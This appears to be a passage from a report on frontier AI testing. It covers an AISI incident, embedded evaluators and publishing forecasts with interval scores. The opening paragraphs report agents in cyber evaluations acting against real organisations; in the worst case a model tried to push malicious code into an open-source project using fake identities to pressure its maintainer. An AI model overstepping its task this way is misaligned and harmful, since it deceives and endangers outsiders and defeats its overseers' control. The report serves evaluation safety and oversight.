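Better models also make testing more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

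AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. It also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

Other testers had similar trouble. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations in July after its models reached real organisations during tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company's name in one test environment turned out to match a real internet domain.

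Stopping was the right response, but it lengthened the time between tests. If a developer tests every three months and a halt adds two, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months can grow 2.1-fold between tests instead of 1.6-fold. Evaluators could shorten such gaps by keeping a second, fully isolated environment ready.

AISI now requires a reason to grant internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Mathur reports that it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download new tools, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

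The incident also suggests a risk in keeping unsolved tasks. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Testers therefore need to isolate the hardest tasks most strictly.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

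Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, when a surprising result is most inconvenient for the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Embedded evaluators could test checkpoints during training and before staff begin to use them. They could also see whether the developer had tested when its own rules required it, which outsiders now have to take on trust. The developer would not have to send a dangerous model to another organisation's computers.

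However, they would depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay. An evaluator who needs permission to publish may be of little use to anyone outside the company. The arrangement needs written rules on who pays, which models the evaluators may test, what they may publish, and whether a bad result can delay a release. Each additional person with access is also another way for a model to leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address that problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project, so even research on independent access may rely on the companies' money.

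### Publishing a forecast before each test

AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts in 2026, and the models still exceeded them. If it had published each forecast with a date and a range, outsiders could now see whether its errors were shrinking. A useful forecast includes a best guess and an 80% range, and specifies the checkpoint, test version, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule.

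To discourage forecasters from giving uselessly wide ranges, readers can use the interval score. For an 80% range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose a model solves 72 out of 100 tasks:

| Predicted range | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 12 | 140 |
| 30 to 80 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
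| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The confident but wrong forecast does worst, and the one that allows for everything does worse than the moderately wide one.

Forecasts like these would also provide the missing trigger for more frequent testing. About one result in ten should land above an 80% range by chance, so one such result calls only for repeating the test. Two in a row would happen by chance about once in a hundred times if the errors are independent, so a developer should then test more often and recalculate its safety buffer.

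Companies may object that a forecast reveals how good an unreleased model is. They can avoid revealing this before the test by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code calculated from its text, and releasing the text afterward. Anyone can then recalculate the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The forecasters should include random characters in the text, since otherwise an outsider could work out the forecast by trying likely numbers.

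A hash doesn't prove that the forecasters hadn't already seen a result. Somebody independent, such as an embedded evaluator, has to record when the first run started. A company could also submit several forecasts and reveal only the best one, so it should use a public list to register a single forecast for each test.

AISI could try this with the next version of Zero Energy, in which it plans to start models both outside and inside the network. Before the first run, it could publish one range for each starting position.
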